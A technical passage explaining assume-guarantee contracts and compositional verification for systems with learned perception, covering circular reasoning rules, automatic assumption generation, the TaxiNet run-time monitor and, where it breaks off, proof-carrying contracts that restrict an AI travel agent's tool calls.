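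In clear weather, an estimate of 20 metres means the true distance is at least 18 metres, so the car stops in time. A full contract for the brake controller would also list the speed, the road surface, and the assumption that the obstacle is stationary and comes into view early enough.

The general rule for joining two saturated contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂ and A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂),

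where ¬ means "every behaviour not in". The formula for G is simple, because the joined system must meet both guarantees. For A, Benveniste and colleagues look for the weakest assumption that lets each part rely on the other. A together with G₂ must ensure A₁, and A together with G₁ must ensure A₂. The largest set with both properties is the one in the formula. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, describe the result as the strongest contract that a system is sure to satisfy if its components satisfy theirs.

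The term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) is needed because A₁ ∩ A₂ alone would require too much of the environment. In the example, A₁ ∩ A₂ requires clear weather and accurate estimates, but the estimator is responsible for accuracy. The extra term adds every behaviour in which some part breaks its guarantee, including all those with clear weather and an estimate more than 2 metres out. So A contains every clear-weather behaviour, whether or not the estimates are accurate. It also contains some foggy behaviours in which the estimates are accurate but the car crashes. These are harmless, because no car whose brake controller satisfies its contract can produce them.

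A different operation is appropriate when two contracts describe the same component, such as one team's contract for the estimator's accuracy and another's for its speed. *Pacti* (2023), which presents a tool for calculating with contracts, includes an operation that requires the environment to meet all the assumptions of both contracts. Using it on the estimator and the brakes, which are separate components, would make the driver responsible for the estimator's accuracy.

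The joined contract still mentions the estimate, which is irrelevant outside the car. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) is about removing such internal variables from contracts written in a restricted form of temporal logic. A simplification may strengthen the assumption or weaken the guarantee, but it must not do the reverse, because the simplified contract could then guarantee more than the parts deliver. In the example, removing the estimate leaves "if the weather is clear, the car stops before the obstacle".

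Now suppose fog increases the estimator's error to 5 metres. When the estimate reaches 20 metres, the obstacle may be only 15 metres away. The car needs 18 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 6.7 m/s (24 km/h). Neither part broke its contract, because the estimator's contract assumes clear weather and the brake controller's assumes an estimate within 2 metres. The joined contract doesn't cover fog either, so the mistake was to drive this car in fog.

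An engineer who knows about the problem can fix it. If the estimator's contract also guarantees an error of at most 5 metres in fog, a controller that brakes at an estimated 23 metres is safe in both kinds of weather, but it brakes earlier than necessary on clear days.

Engineers often don't know all the conditions in which a part will operate. Benveniste and colleagues report that incomplete descriptions of these conditions, which may omit failure rates or interference through shared resources, are a recurrent cause of rework between manufacturers and their suppliers. They think contracts may be most valuable for forcing people to write these conditions down. This takes effort. Even their requirements for a simple parking garage were too complex to handle by hand, and they needed a prototype tool.

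### What a contract leaves open

The estimator's denotation gives an exact output for every possible image, including images of fog and images of nothing. Its contract is partial, allowing any output in fog and any number within 2 metres of the true value in clear weather. The contract also leaves out how the estimator works.

Contracts make parts much easier to replace, because an engineer can install any part whose contract refines the old one. If the engineer relied on denotations instead, the new part would have to compute the same function as the old one, and retraining a network almost always changes its function. Under the contract, an estimator that stays within 1 metre in clear weather and light rain would be an acceptable replacement. The old contract also covers clear nights, so it would rule out an estimator that stays within half a metre but only in daylight.

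Benveniste and colleagues show that when parts have compatible contracts, replacing each contract with one that refines it produces a joined contract that refines the old joined contract. Suppliers can therefore work separately. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to updates of learned components. They argue that engineers need not reverify the complete system if they can show that the new component meets the same contract and interface requirements.

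However, replacing a part preserves only the properties that follow from the contracts. Suppose the old estimator underestimated distances in fog, so the car always stopped early and nobody noticed that the estimator's contract didn't cover fog. A new estimator could satisfy the same contract, overestimate distances in fog by 5 metres, and cause a crash.

Hiding detail also reduces performance. The 20-metre threshold allows for the largest estimation error and the longest delay at once, even if the two never coincide in practice. Kanno and colleagues note that designs become more cautious as engineers divide a system more finely, because each subsystem must allow for uncertainty in how the others behave. Larger subsystems lose less performance but are harder to analyse.

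### Which properties of a learned part can be specified

Some properties of a trained network are easy to write down formally. Let f be the function that the network computes.

| Property | Formal statement | What it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Output range | f(x) lies between a and b for every allowed input x | Inputs and outputs |
| Robustness | f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most ε whenever x and x′ differ by at most δ | Inputs and outputs |
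| Monotonicity | f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′ | Inputs and outputs |
| Accuracy | f(x) is within 2 metres of the true distance | Inputs, outputs and the world |
| Recognition | f(x) is "pedestrian" exactly when x shows a pedestrian | A concept with no formal definition over pixels |

Monotonicity is useful when the inputs are named quantities. Suppose a learned brake controller takes distance and speed as inputs and, at a given speed, never brakes less hard for a nearer obstacle. If it brakes fully at 18 metres and 15 m/s, it also brakes fully at every shorter distance at that speed, so one check covers all those distances. Image inputs have no such ordering, since no change to the pixels corresponds simply to "nearer".

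A verifier can directly check only the properties that mention just inputs and outputs, and these are not enough to ensure safety. If a network outputs 50 metres for every image, its output stays in range, is perfectly robust, and never decreases when the input increases, but a car relying on it would drive into the obstacle at full speed.

The braking proof needs a guarantee of accuracy, such as "within 2 metres in clear weather". This statement is short and precise, so it satisfies premise 2. Most of the difficulty is in showing that the deployed part meets it, as premise 4 requires. The true distance and the weather aren't inputs to the network, so nobody can prove the statement from the network alone. A proof also needs a model of how distances and weather produce images, such as the image generator in the verification competition. Without such a model, engineers have to rely on measurements,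 and the guarantee becomes statistical.

Recognition is harder to specify than distance, which has a unit and can be measured with a laser. No instrument detects pedestrians, and people would disagree about some cases, such as a cyclist pushing a bicycle or a face behind a windscreen.

### Specifying the car instead of the network

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, use this example, a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and ask what its specification could be. They conclude that engineers may not need one and should instead specify the whole system, or at least a larger subsystem whose behaviour they can state precisely. For a self-driving car, they suggest requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving, which doesn't mention the learned component.

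Engineers can then derive what the part must do for the whole to work. In the braking example, the car must start to respond at least 18 metres from the obstacle, and the controller brakes when the estimated distance falls to 20 metres. So the estimate must have fallen to 20 metres or below by the time the true distance is 18 metres. This is a much weaker requirement than accuracy to within 2 metres at all times. It always allows underestimates, and it allows an error of 50 metres in either direction when the obstacle is 100 metres away.

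The requirement is too weak, because an estimator that always outputs 0 satisfies it and the car never moves. A specification derived for a part can only be as complete as the specification of the whole, so the engineer has to add another requirement for the whole car, perhaps that it doesn't brake when the road is clear for 40 metres. The engineer then derives from it that the estimate must stay above 20 at such distances.

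In contract theory, the quotient of a contract for the whole and a contract for the existing parts is the weakest contract that the missing part could have. Benveniste and colleagues stated in 2015 that no quotient existed for contracts of the form (A, G), but *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* covers the quotient alongside composition.

The approach of Seshia and colleagues works well when the car should treat all objects alike, because then nobody has to define "pedestrian", but less well when the right action depends on what the object is. If a car must stop for a child but may drive through a drifting plastic bag, the specification of the whole car must distinguish the two, so someone still has to define these categories.

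Seshia and colleagues also accept that engineers want some specification for the learned component to test it. They suggest that an approximate one, inferred from examples of its behaviour, could be enough for this.

Another proposal is to choose assumptions that the system can monitor while it runs. "The weather is clear" could become "the visibility sensor reads at least 200 metres". This may be a stronger assumption than the proof needs, because the weakest sufficient one might be impossible to monitor, but it lets the car react when the assumption fails. If the car slowed to 13.5 m/s in fog, it would need just under 15 metres to stop, including the delay, so braking at an estimated 20 metres would again be safe with an error of 5 metres.

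### Assumptions that researchers leave out

Researchers who prove guarantees about systems with learned parts rarely write down what they assume about those parts. The best evidence is *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), a survey of 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Of these papers, 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about assurance at run time. Li et al. extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand, gave each one or more tags, and tried to write every assumption formally.

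Assumptions about models made up 53.8% of the 637 tags, mostly claims that a chosen mathematical description has a certain form or is faithful to the real system. Sensing and perception together made up only 8.5%, although safety was the most common kind of guarantee. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare, and the few that appeared were typically properties fixed during training, such as a Lipschitz bound. Most guarantees for systems with neural networks treated the network as another smooth function. Li and colleagues say this makes it hard to tell whether anyone examined the network's properties or whether the guarantee depends on them.

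One paper states its sensing assumption well. It proves safety on the condition that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, which an engineer can check against a real sensor.

Li and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their survey. They may have counted some assumptions about networks under their broad tag for mathematical descriptions, and some papers may omit assumptions for lack of space. The sample probably contains too many papers on modelling and too few on deployed systems, so it may not reflect engineering practice. The survey also can't show that assumptions about networks are impossible to state. Li and colleagues believe existing methods are enough for researchers to report many of them, including calibration errors, limits on operating conditions and minimum detection rates for the objects that matter most to safety.

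A simulator can also contain unstated assumptions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm designed to grasp debris in space, for which engineers wrote 20 requirements. Tests on a physical arm showed that the hardware fell short of some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

### When two parts mean different things by the same number

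Two contracts can also appear compatible when their variables refer to different things. Suppose the estimator measures distance from the camera, which sits 1.5 metres behind the front bumper, and the brake controller treats the number as the distance from the bumper. In clear weather, an estimate of 20 metres could then mean that the bumper is only 16.5 metres from the obstacle, in which case the car overruns by 1.5 metres. An estimate a tenth of a second old causes an error of the same size, because the car covers 1.5 metres in that time. Each part satisfies its contract as its designers understood it, but whoever joined the contracts mistakenly used one variable for two different distances.

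Zheng and colleagues argue that contracts are insufficient unless the interfaces between parts preserve the meaning the contracts depend on. In their view, an interface should specify a value's units, coordinate system, period of validity, uncertainty and origin, as well as its data type. They also want engineers to verify the conversion of a network's output into a symbol such as "pedestrian" or "safe to land", because a wrong conversion can still produce output in a valid format.

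They also want components to be able to report "unknown". An estimator that must always output a number will output one even in fog, and the brake controller can't distinguish that number from a reliable estimate. If the estimator can report "unknown", the brake controller's contract has to cover that case, for example by guaranteeing that the car slows down.

Zheng and colleagues present a research agenda and don't measure how often lost meaning causes failures. They also say that a written contract for a learned component records the conditions in which the component should work and the properties its outputs should have, but doesn't by itself guarantee that the component has those properties.

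## How proofs about parts become a proof about the whole

Premise 3 requires the statements about the parts to entail the property we want the whole to have. For the warehouse cart, a short calculation of stopping distance was enough. Computer scientists have also worked out general rules for this step, called assume-guarantee rules. They apply to properties that are true or false of each run, such as "the cart never hits a person while moving". Properties of sets of runs are covered later. The simplest rule is easy to prove, but the obvious rule for parts that rely on each other is wrong, and researchers spent years repairing it.

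### The basic rule

The rules use triples ⟨A, M, P⟩, where M is a component, A is an assumption and P is a property. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) defines a triple as true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. This is close to saying that M satisfies a contract with assumption A and guarantee P. If A is simply "true", M ensures P without any assumption.

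Write M₁ ∥ M₂ for the system in which M₁ and M₂ run together. The basic rule is:

> If ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩.

To prove it, take any run of M₁ ∥ M₂. Both components must allow this run. M₂ allows only runs that satisfy A, so A holds. If a run allowed by M₁ satisfies A, it also satisfies P, so P holds too.

*On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) extends the rule to a chain of components, each assuming what the previous one guarantees. The distance estimator and brake controller in the last section form a chain of two.

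The rule can greatly reduce the work of model checkers, programs that verify a system by exploring every state it can reach. A state of the whole consists of one state for each part, so the numbers of states multiply. Two parts with 1,000 states each can have a million joint states. If A can be written as a machine with 10 states, checking M₁ together with A involves at most 10,000 states, and so does checking M₂ against A. The reduction is larger with more parts. Ten parts with 1,000 states each can have 10³⁰ joint states, too many for any computer to explore. If a ten-state assumption is enough at each join, ten separate checks involve at most about a million states in total.

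The saving disappears if A is complicated. Namjoshi and Trefler point out that whenever the whole system satisfies P, the basic rule can prove it, because A can be a full description of M₂. But then checking the first triple means exploring the whole system, so premise 3 is useful in practice only if premise 2 holds.

### When two parts rely on each other

Parts in a closed loop often rely on each other. The cart's detector may need the cart to move slowly to get sharp images, while the speed controller may need accurate detections to slow the cart at the right time. The basic rule doesn't work here, because each guarantee can be proved only after the other.

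If M₁ guarantees P₁ assuming P₂, and M₂ guarantees P₂ assuming P₁, then the two together sometimes guarantee both properties, but not always. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows this with two small programs. Each has one variable, which starts at 0, and at every step sets it to the previous value of the other program's variable.

The first contract requires each program's variable to always be 0 if the other's is. Both programs satisfy it, and induction on time steps shows that both variables stay at 0. Both are 0 at the start, and if both are 0 at step n, each program copies a 0, so both are 0 at step n + 1.

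Now give each program the contract "my variable is eventually 1 if the other's is". Both programs satisfy this too, since each would copy a 1 if the other produced one. But neither ever does, so both variables stay at 0 forever, and the tempting rule leads to the wrong conclusion that both reach 1. Similarly, if two carts at a narrow door each have the contract "I eventually go through if the other does", both can wait forever without breaking it.

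"Always 0" is a safety property, and "eventually 1" is a liveness property. As Lamport (1998) explains in *Composition*, a safety property rules out something bad, and any violation happens at a particular point in the run. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, and no finite part of a run can refute it because the good thing might still happen later. If one of the "always 0" guarantees failed, there would be a first moment of failure, and the program responsible would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held. But when two carts wait for ever, there is no first moment of failure.

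Even for safety properties, the circular rule works only if there is a delay somewhere in the circle. Suppose each program copies the other's present value instead of its previous one. Then the only constraint is that the two variables are equal, so both could jump from 0 to 5 together. Each program still satisfies the property that its variable is always 0 if the other's is, because the other's variable is not always 0 in that run.

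Abadi and Lamport fix this by strengthening each contract so that the guarantee may become false only after the assumption has. The guarantee must hold at the first step, and if the assumption holds through step n, the guarantee must hold through step n + 1. When each part's guarantee is the other's assumption, both then hold at every step, by the same induction as before. Programs that copy each other's current value don't satisfy these stronger contracts, because they can break the guarantee and the assumption at the same step.

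Namjoshi and Trefler credit Misra and Chandy, and also Jones, with introducing assume-guarantee methods in 1981, building on earlier methods that reasoned about all processes at once. Misra and Chandy used induction over the messages that processes exchange. Jones specified how much interference a program must tolerate from others and how much it may cause. Pnueli then extended the approach to temporal logic, a language for statements such as "always" and "eventually", with rules for liveness as well as safety. *Composing Specifications* (1993), by Abadi and Lamport, used ordinary implication, which they later replaced with the stronger reading. In a note on that paper, Lamport recalls that they convinced themselves of incorrect results several times, and found the errors only when they tried to write structured proofs.

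### Proving that something eventually happens

Liveness needs a different way to avoid circular reasoning. Abadi and Lamport's rule allows a part's liveness guarantee to rely only on facts that follow from safety properties, so it doesn't cover the carts' contracts. The simplest remedy is to have cart 1 go first unconditionally and cart 2 follow. This removes the circularity, so the basic rule proves that both carts get through. Abadi and Lamport's rule still can't prove it, because cart 2 relies on cart 1's liveness. Namjoshi and Trefler use a similar pair of programs to show that the rule can't prove some true conclusions.

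A deadline is often a better remedy. "Both carts are through within 60 seconds" is a safety property, since any violation happens at a definite moment. Under the stronger contracts, each cart must then be through by second 60 even if the other is not, because the other cart does not violate its contract until that moment. A cart that only waits fails this check, so an engineer would find the problem by examining that cart alone. Most requirements on physical systems should have deadlines anyway, since a guarantee that a car will eventually brake does not ensure that it brakes in time.

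Another approach is to find a number that falls at every step until the system reaches its goal. A proof about single steps then shows that the system eventually gets there. Control engineers use such numbers, called Lyapunov functions, to certify that a system is stable, meaning roughly that it settles near a target and stays there.

Suppose two carts carry a long beam between them, and each adjusts its position by watching the other. At every step, each cart's error is at most half the other's previous error, plus 1 centimetre. Let V be the larger of the two errors. The next value of V is at most V/2 + 1, which is less than V whenever V is above 2. If V starts at 10 centimetres, the bound falls to 6 after one step, then to 4, 3 and 2.5, and approaches 2. The bounds on the individual carts therefore give a certificate for the pair. If each cart's error could instead be 1.2 times the other's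 previous error, plus 1 centimetre, the bound would grow from 10 to 13 and then 16.6. Each cart would still respond to a limited disturbance with a limited error, but together they could drop the beam.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, published in April, extend assume-guarantee rules to certificates like these. Their starting point is a machine with a set of states that count as safe. An engineer has to show two things about it:

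- If the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe.
- In every safe state, the output meets the guarantee.

To connect several machines, the engineer then checks that their guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply each machine's own assumption, and that their guarantees imply the guarantee wanted for the whole. Each machine's output depends only on its state, so an input can affect the output only from the next step on. The reasoning needs this delay because it is circular, with each guarantee depending on an assumption that the guarantees are used to prove.

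Capucci and Myers generalise this scheme to systems governed by differential equations, and to Lyapunov functions for systems with outside inputs. Their paper is about the algebra of such proofs, and they leave practical tools to future work. Such tools would be valuable for AI systems that control machinery, because engineers often need to prove that a closed loop is stable.

### Why no circular rule covers every case

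A rule is sound if it never proves anything false, and complete if it can prove everything true. The repaired circular rules are sound, but they can fail to prove true properties of very simple systems. In one of Namjoshi and Trefler's examples, two programs each have a left-hand value and a right-hand value, all initially "true". At every step, each program sets its left-hand value to the other program's old right-hand value, and its right-hand value to its own old left-hand value. All four values therefore stay true. But one standard rule can't prove even that both left-hand values stay true, because each depends on a right-hand value that the contracts don't mention. If the engineer adds the right-hand values to the contracts, the proof succeeds.

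Maier (2003) proves in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that no rule of this general kind can avoid such gaps. Maier considers rules with premises like those of the tempting rule, plus a side condition that prevents unsound uses. Such a rule is complete if the side condition holds whenever the premises and the conclusion are all true. It is compositional if the premises and the side condition can be checked by examining one part at a time.

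Suppose a car has two detectors and stops if either reports an obstacle. Each detector misses exactly one kind of obstacle. Let P be "the car stops for every obstacle". P holds unless both detectors miss the same kind. Each detector trivially guarantees P assuming P, so the premises hold for every pair of detectors, and the side condition has to separate the safe pairs from the unsafe ones.

Suppose the side condition consists of ten yes-or-no questions about each detector. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, so among 1,025 detectors that miss different things, at least two have the same answers. Suppose one of these misses prams and the other misses traffic cones. A complete rule must approve a car with both detectors, because that car is safe. But since the answers are identical, the rule also approves a car with two detectors that miss prams, so it is unsound. Adding more questions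 doesn't help if there is no limit to the kinds of object that a detector might miss. Maier's theorem generalizes this argument and applies to several circular rules that researchers had already published.

The theorem still allows sound rules that cover only some cases. These can still be very useful, and verification tools rely on them. Maier also reports a rule that is sound and complete but requires examining both parts together.

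Engineers can also supply extra statements. If the first detector misses only prams, let A be "the car stops for prams". The first detector guarantees P assuming A, and the second guarantees A, so the basic rule proves P. Namjoshi and Trefler give a circular rule that is sound and complete because it allows extra statements of this kind. They also show how to turn its proofs into non-circular ones and back, so circular reasoning is convenient but doesn't prove anything new.

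However, somebody has to find the right extra statement. Maier describes this as accepting a harder search for a proof in exchange for simpler systems to check. A regulator therefore can't conclude much from a failed compositional proof, since the system may be safe and the engineers may just not have found the right A.

### Finding assumptions automatically

Computers can do some of this searching. For a component M and a property P, the weakest assumption rules out only behavior that would lead to a violation of P. M and another component are guaranteed to satisfy P together if and only if the other component satisfies this assumption.

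Suppose a cart is 3 metres from a person and moves 1 metre per step. Before each step, its detector reports either "person" or "clear". After "clear", the cart keeps going. After "person", it brakes but moves one more metre before stopping for good. What must the detector do for the cart to stop before it reaches the person?

Păsăreanu and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the violation. It first marks as lost every state in which the detector can no longer prevent a collision. For example, if the cart is still moving when it is 1 metre from the person, it will hit them whatever the detector reports. The algorithm then forbids the reports that lead to lost states. The cart reaches a lost state only if the first two reports are both "clear", so the weakest assumption is "at least one of the first two reports is 'person'". This is much weaker than requiring the detector to be right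 every time.

Building the weakest assumption can take a lot of computation, because the tool has to explore all of M and one step of the algorithm can turn a machine with n states into one with up to 2ⁿ states.

The weakest assumption is also often more than a proof needs. If the detector always reports "person" from 3 metres away, the simpler assumption "the first report is 'person'" is enough. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, find such assumptions with L*, an algorithm that learns a finite-state machine from the answers to a series of queries. Each query asks whether the assumption should allow a particular sequence of reports, and a model checker answers it by trying the sequence on M₁. L* then proposes an assumption A, and the model checker tests it as follows:

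1. It checks ⟨A, M₁, P⟩. If this fails, A allows a sequence that leads to a violation, and L* makes A stricter.
2. Otherwise it checks ⟨true, M₂, A⟩. If this succeeds, the basic rule proves P.
3. If the second check fails, M₂ can produce a sequence that A forbids. The checker tries that sequence on M₁. If it causes a violation, the system has a real fault. If not, A was too strict, and L* relaxes it.

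For finite-state systems, as Barringer, Giannakopoulou and Pasareanu (2003) note, this process always ends with either a proof or an example of a violation.

A related method looks for inductive invariants, which are properties that hold at the start and that every step preserves. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) describes how to find one for each component separately. Each component's steps only have to preserve that component's invariant, and together these invariants form one for the whole system. Two case studies provided evidence that this method finds invariants more efficiently.

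### Does splitting a proof save work?

Lamport helped develop the rules for circular reasoning but later criticized them sharply. In *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, Lamport argues that reasoning separately about components is "of little use". A bridge engineer breaks the calculations into small steps, but doesn't usually break the bridge into smaller bridges and analyse each one. Lamport recommends treating computer systems the same way, describing the whole system with one formula and splitting the proof wherever the logic makes that convenient, for example into cases.

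In a later note on *Composition*, Lamport calls the whole approach "rather silly" and gives mutual exclusion as an example. A mutual exclusion algorithm ensures that two processes never use the same resource at once, as when two carts share an aisle wide enough for only one. Because this requirement is about how the carts' movements relate to each other, a contract for one cart would have to describe much of what the other does, and separating them would gain little.

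Experimental evidence supports this view. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, compared assume-guarantee checking, with automatically generated assumptions, against checking the whole system at once for a set of systems and properties. They tried every way of dividing each system into two groups of components, which means 511 divisions for a system with ten components. They used two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA, and made the systems larger by adding copies of repeated tasks. They called the results discouraging. Assume-guarantee checking could handle a larger system than whole-system checking in only a few cases, and then only a few sizes larger.

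In other cases, people chose the divisions with care. Abadi and Lamport report that splitting proofs let people use automatic procedures on problems that had previously needed proofs guided entirely by hand. Namjoshi and Trefler cite McMillan's 1998 verification of Tomasulo's algorithm, which processors use to run instructions out of order. But Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You Assume, We Guarantee*, used the method on large verification problems and found that success depended critically on building suitable simplified models of the parts.

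So splitting a system doesn't reliably make it easier to verify, but it can help a great deal if little information passes between the parts. Namjoshi and Trefler prove that the extra statements in their rule need to mention only the variables that the parts share, provided that any outside assumption also mentions only those variables. A well-designed program should have few shared variables. For Russell's proposal, this suggests that designers need to plan for proofs from the start, rather than build a system first and expect to find a division that makes it easy to verify.

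Checking parts separately can also reveal faults that a check of the whole would miss. Blundell, Giannakopoulou and Pasareanu (2005) found that one component of a NASA software system didn't match its design. The mismatch didn't make the system violate the property they were examining, so checking the whole would not have detected it. It could still matter later if engineers relied on the design when replacing another part.

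### When nobody can check the whole

Comparing the effort of checking parts with the effort of checking the whole system makes sense only if engineers can check the whole. A supplier of reusable components can't, because the rest of the system may not exist yet. Systems with learned perception are even harder to check as a whole. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu consider a car whose camera takes colour pictures of 1,000 by 600 pixels. There are 256¹⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures, a number with more than four million digits.

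One proposal is to prove as much as possible about the network and write it into a contract. Suppose the car must stop within 3 seconds if a traffic light is red. Standard methods can show that the brakes and the vehicle do this whenever the network's output is "red". For the network, an algorithm looks for groups of similar training images with the same label. A verifier then tries to prove that the network gives this label to every image in the region around each group. Combining the network's contract with the one for the brakes and vehicle proves that the car stops in time for every image in the verified "red" regions. There is no proof for other images, so the car needs a monitor that detects when an image falls outside these regions and triggers a safe response.

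Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu tested the regional part of this method on a network that advises drones on how to avoid collisions. They started from about 2.7 million inputs with known correct answers and verified 177 regions. The network always gives the right advice in 125 of them, but in the other 52 they could rule out only particular kinds of wrong advice. Each input consists of just five physical quantities, such as distance and speed, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

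In their 2023 work, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues leave the camera and the network out of the model. They compute the weakest assumption, A, from the controller and the physics of the vehicle, which standard tools can analyse. This establishes the first triple in the basic rule, ⟨A, M₁, P⟩. They consider it infeasible to prove the second, ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, because M₂ contains the network, the camera and whatever the camera might see. Engineers then know exactly what the network has to do for the vehicle to be safe, but have no proof that it will.

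## Guarantees for a system whose learned part is unproved

An engineer who can't prove that a network meets its specification can still check each output while the system runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried this in 2023 on an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a network with 24 layers, takes each camera picture of the taxiway and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller then chooses whether to go straight, turn left or turn right. For safety, the researchers' industrial partner required the aircraft always to stay within 8 metres of the centre line and to point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

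### Deriving the requirement from the other parts

Păsăreanu and colleagues separated the controller and a model of the aircraft's movement from the camera and TaxiNet. They first checked the controller and movement model assuming that every estimate is correct, and found that the aircraft stays within both limits. They then let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong to find out which errors matter.

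The analysis needs a finite number of positions. The coarsest version divides the taxiway into left, middle and right bands, with the middle band extending 2.7 metres either side of the centre line. It also divides headings into left, straight (within about 12 degrees) and right, which gives nine possible estimates.

Working backwards from violations, as in the cart example, their algorithm produces a requirement for each situation, such as these three:

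| True position and heading | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Middle, pointing straight | Any | 9 |
| Right, pointing straight | Straight or left | 6 |
| Right, pointing right | Left | 3 |

In the last row, the aircraft will leave the taxiway if it goes straight and will exceed 35 degrees if it turns further right, so it has to turn left. The controller turns left for the correct estimate, "right, pointing right", and for two wrong ones, "right, pointing straight" and "middle, pointing right". The wrong estimates are harmless because they produce the same command. In the first row, no single estimate can cause a violation, so the network may output anything.

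The industrial partner is using these requirements to work out what the network must do. Engineers can test a network against them with labelled pictures, but can't check them in operation, because they refer to the aircraft's true position, which is unknown then and which the network is there to estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed a second assumption that refers only to the network's estimates.

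On the coarsest grid, this second assumption has 7 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99. On the finest grid, which has 101 bands, the assumption has 301 states and the model has 92,709. A laptop computed this larger assumption in about 80 seconds. The assumption is so small because it needs only one state for each combination of band and heading that the aircraft can reach in the model. The model starts from a known position and gives each command one fixed effect, so the commands determine where the aircraft is. The assumption uses them to track the aircraft and rules out any estimate that would produce an unsafe command.

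The guarantee therefore covers any network, camera and lighting, but it relies heavily on the model of how the aircraft moves. In that model, an aircraft that starts in the middle of the taxiway and pointing straight could go straight forever without a camera. On a real taxiway, wind could push the aircraft off course, and a monitor based on estimates alone would keep tracking where the aircraft should be. If commands in the model could have several effects, the assumption would have to be stricter. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that for some systems no assumption about estimates alone is enough.

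### When the monitor trips

Nobody has proved that the camera and TaxiNet satisfy this assumption. It serves instead as a run-time monitor, which checks whether each estimate is permitted and, if not, stops the system before the controller acts on it. Model checking confirmed that, in the model, the monitored system never breaks either limit.

How often the monitor trips depends on the network's error rates, which Păsăreanu and colleagues took from 11,108 images. When the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, the network correctly estimates both band and heading only 31% of the time. Tolerating harmless errors raises the share of acceptable estimates to 74%, but the monitor stops the system in the other 26% of cases. An aircraft in the middle and pointing straight gets into this position whenever a wrong estimate makes it turn right, which happens for 29% of images. At these rates,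 the monitor would trip by the second image in about 8% of runs.

A more accurate network trips the monitor less often. But for both versions of TaxiNet tested, the chance that the monitor trips tends to 1 as the run gets longer.

The system then aborts, and the model ends there, with no command for stopping. The proof therefore doesn't cover how the aircraft comes to rest, and an aircraft that is on the right and pointing right has little room to stop. Stopping is at least a plausible response on a taxiway, but it isn't possible for an aircraft in the air.

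*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025), by some of the same researchers, describes a method intended to improve on aborting at the first bad estimate. The network outputs a set of possible positions instead of one. The researchers calibrate it on separate images so that the set contains the true position with a chosen probability, such as 95%. That probability holds only if the calibration images resemble the ones the aircraft will encounter. The aircraft may then take only actions that count as safe for every position in the set, and it gets stuck if there are none.

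Scarbro and colleagues calculated how this would work for a simulated robot on a taxiway, over runs of up to 30 steps. With the probability at 95%, the robot completed more runs than one that acted only on the network's best estimate. Raising the probability to 99% or 99.5% made the sets larger. The robot then failed less often, but it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than the one using the best estimate. A stuck robot could take another picture, halt or alert a human operator, but the study does not include these responses. Scarbro and colleagues also leave to future work a proof that bounds the overall chance of failure when perception is imperfect.

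It also helps to know how likely the aircraft is to go wrong without a monitor. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, point out that contracts "cannot quantify system safety if the contracts are not met". They measured TaxiNet's errors separately in different lighting and found that it judged heading correctly for 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They then calculated the chance that the aircraft deviates too far within 40 steps, assuming at least a 90% chance that it starts in the middle and pointing straight. In the worst case, this was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. Pooling the images gave 30.7%, which is far too high for bright light and far too low for the dark. Such figures could justify a rule against using the system in the dark, but they rest on measured error rates,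 so they hold only if the images are representative.

### Making an agent prove each action

Engineers could work out TaxiNet's acceptable outputs in advance because it had so few possible outputs. An AI agent that arranges travel can write any message and request any payment, so nobody can list its acceptable outputs in advance. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead restricts the agent to a fixed set of tools and requires it to submit, with each call to a tool, a machine-checkable proof that the call respects a formal agreement between the parties. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

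In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Each tool has a description D of the states that can arise during a call, including changes that outsiders cause in the meantime. To make a call with input i, the agent must prove:

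> Whenever a state s satisfies the agreement and fits what the agent can see, every state s′ with D(i, s, s′) also satisfies the agreement.

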